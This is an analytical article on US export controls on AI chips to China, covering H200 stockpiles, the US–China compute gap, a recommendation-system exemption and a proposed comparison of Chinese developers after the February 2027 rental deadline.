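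Other chips are in storage. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, a large number of Nvidia's H200 chips are reportedly in Hong Kong. The United States has approved the H200 for sale to China, but the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports to help domestic chipmakers, so releasing the stock would take a decision in Beijing. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also appear to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, which they will probably use to get through the shortage.

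ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in south-east Asia, and the Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so approving all of them would have increased China's compute for advanced training by roughly a third. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, that is about two months of growth. The gain would have been noticeable, but much smaller than the sixteenfold difference between the US and China.

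Ending every restriction wouldn't quickly remove that difference, because there aren't enough spare chips. With AI memory almost fully booked through 2028, Chinese companies would have to outbid American ones. Their compute would grow faster, but the increase would take years. The difference would shrink faster if AI investment had slumped and chip factories had unsold stock.

Extra chips would also help China less than the current figures suggest. The 13 months that American companies gain from their compute can't just be added to China's position to put it six months ahead. Distillation and other copying already make up part of the difference, and they become less useful as Chinese models approach the best American ones. Epoch AI notes that copying mainly helps a company catch up, while overtaking others requires it to develop new methods.

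One exemption in the November rule could create a hidden overhang. Chinese companies can still rent chips to rank, filter or suggest content, for example in a video app. ChinaTalk warns that a broad reading of this exemption could undermine the rule. The same chips can train language models, so a company that built a large cluster for video recommendations could switch it to training without waiting for new hardware, though this would break the rule.

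If China can make enough AI chips of its own, American export controls will hold back fewer chips each year, and ending them will release fewer. UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That estimate measures market share rather than computing power, and Chinese chipmakers still have trouble making advanced memory.

### A test that begins in February 2027

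Foreign data centres that already rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies must get permission to continue by 17 February 2027. Some Chinese developers may then quickly lose much of their compute, while others lose little. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than most on overseas data centres, and DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's chips. Researchers could compare how far each company's models fall behind over the following year. If the companies that lose the most chips fall back as far as expected from their lost compute, shortages probably don't lead to better methods quickly enough to matter. If they keep up, the next step would be to train a large model with their new methods and see whether the advantage grows with scale.

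American companies made their models harder to distil at about the same time, which could affect the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects limits on distillation to affect post-training sooner and limits on rented chips to affect large pre-training runs. So it would help to compare the companies' models before post-training as well, for instance by measuring how well they predict new text. Developers that release open models could publish these pre-trained versions.

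Better counts of chips would also help. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million H100e by two separate methods, but ChinaTalk was confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten. The main difficulty was counting rented and smuggled chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must now keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers. If the Commerce Department published totals from these records every few months, outsiders could see how many rented chips Chinese companies had given up and how many of those were still unrented.
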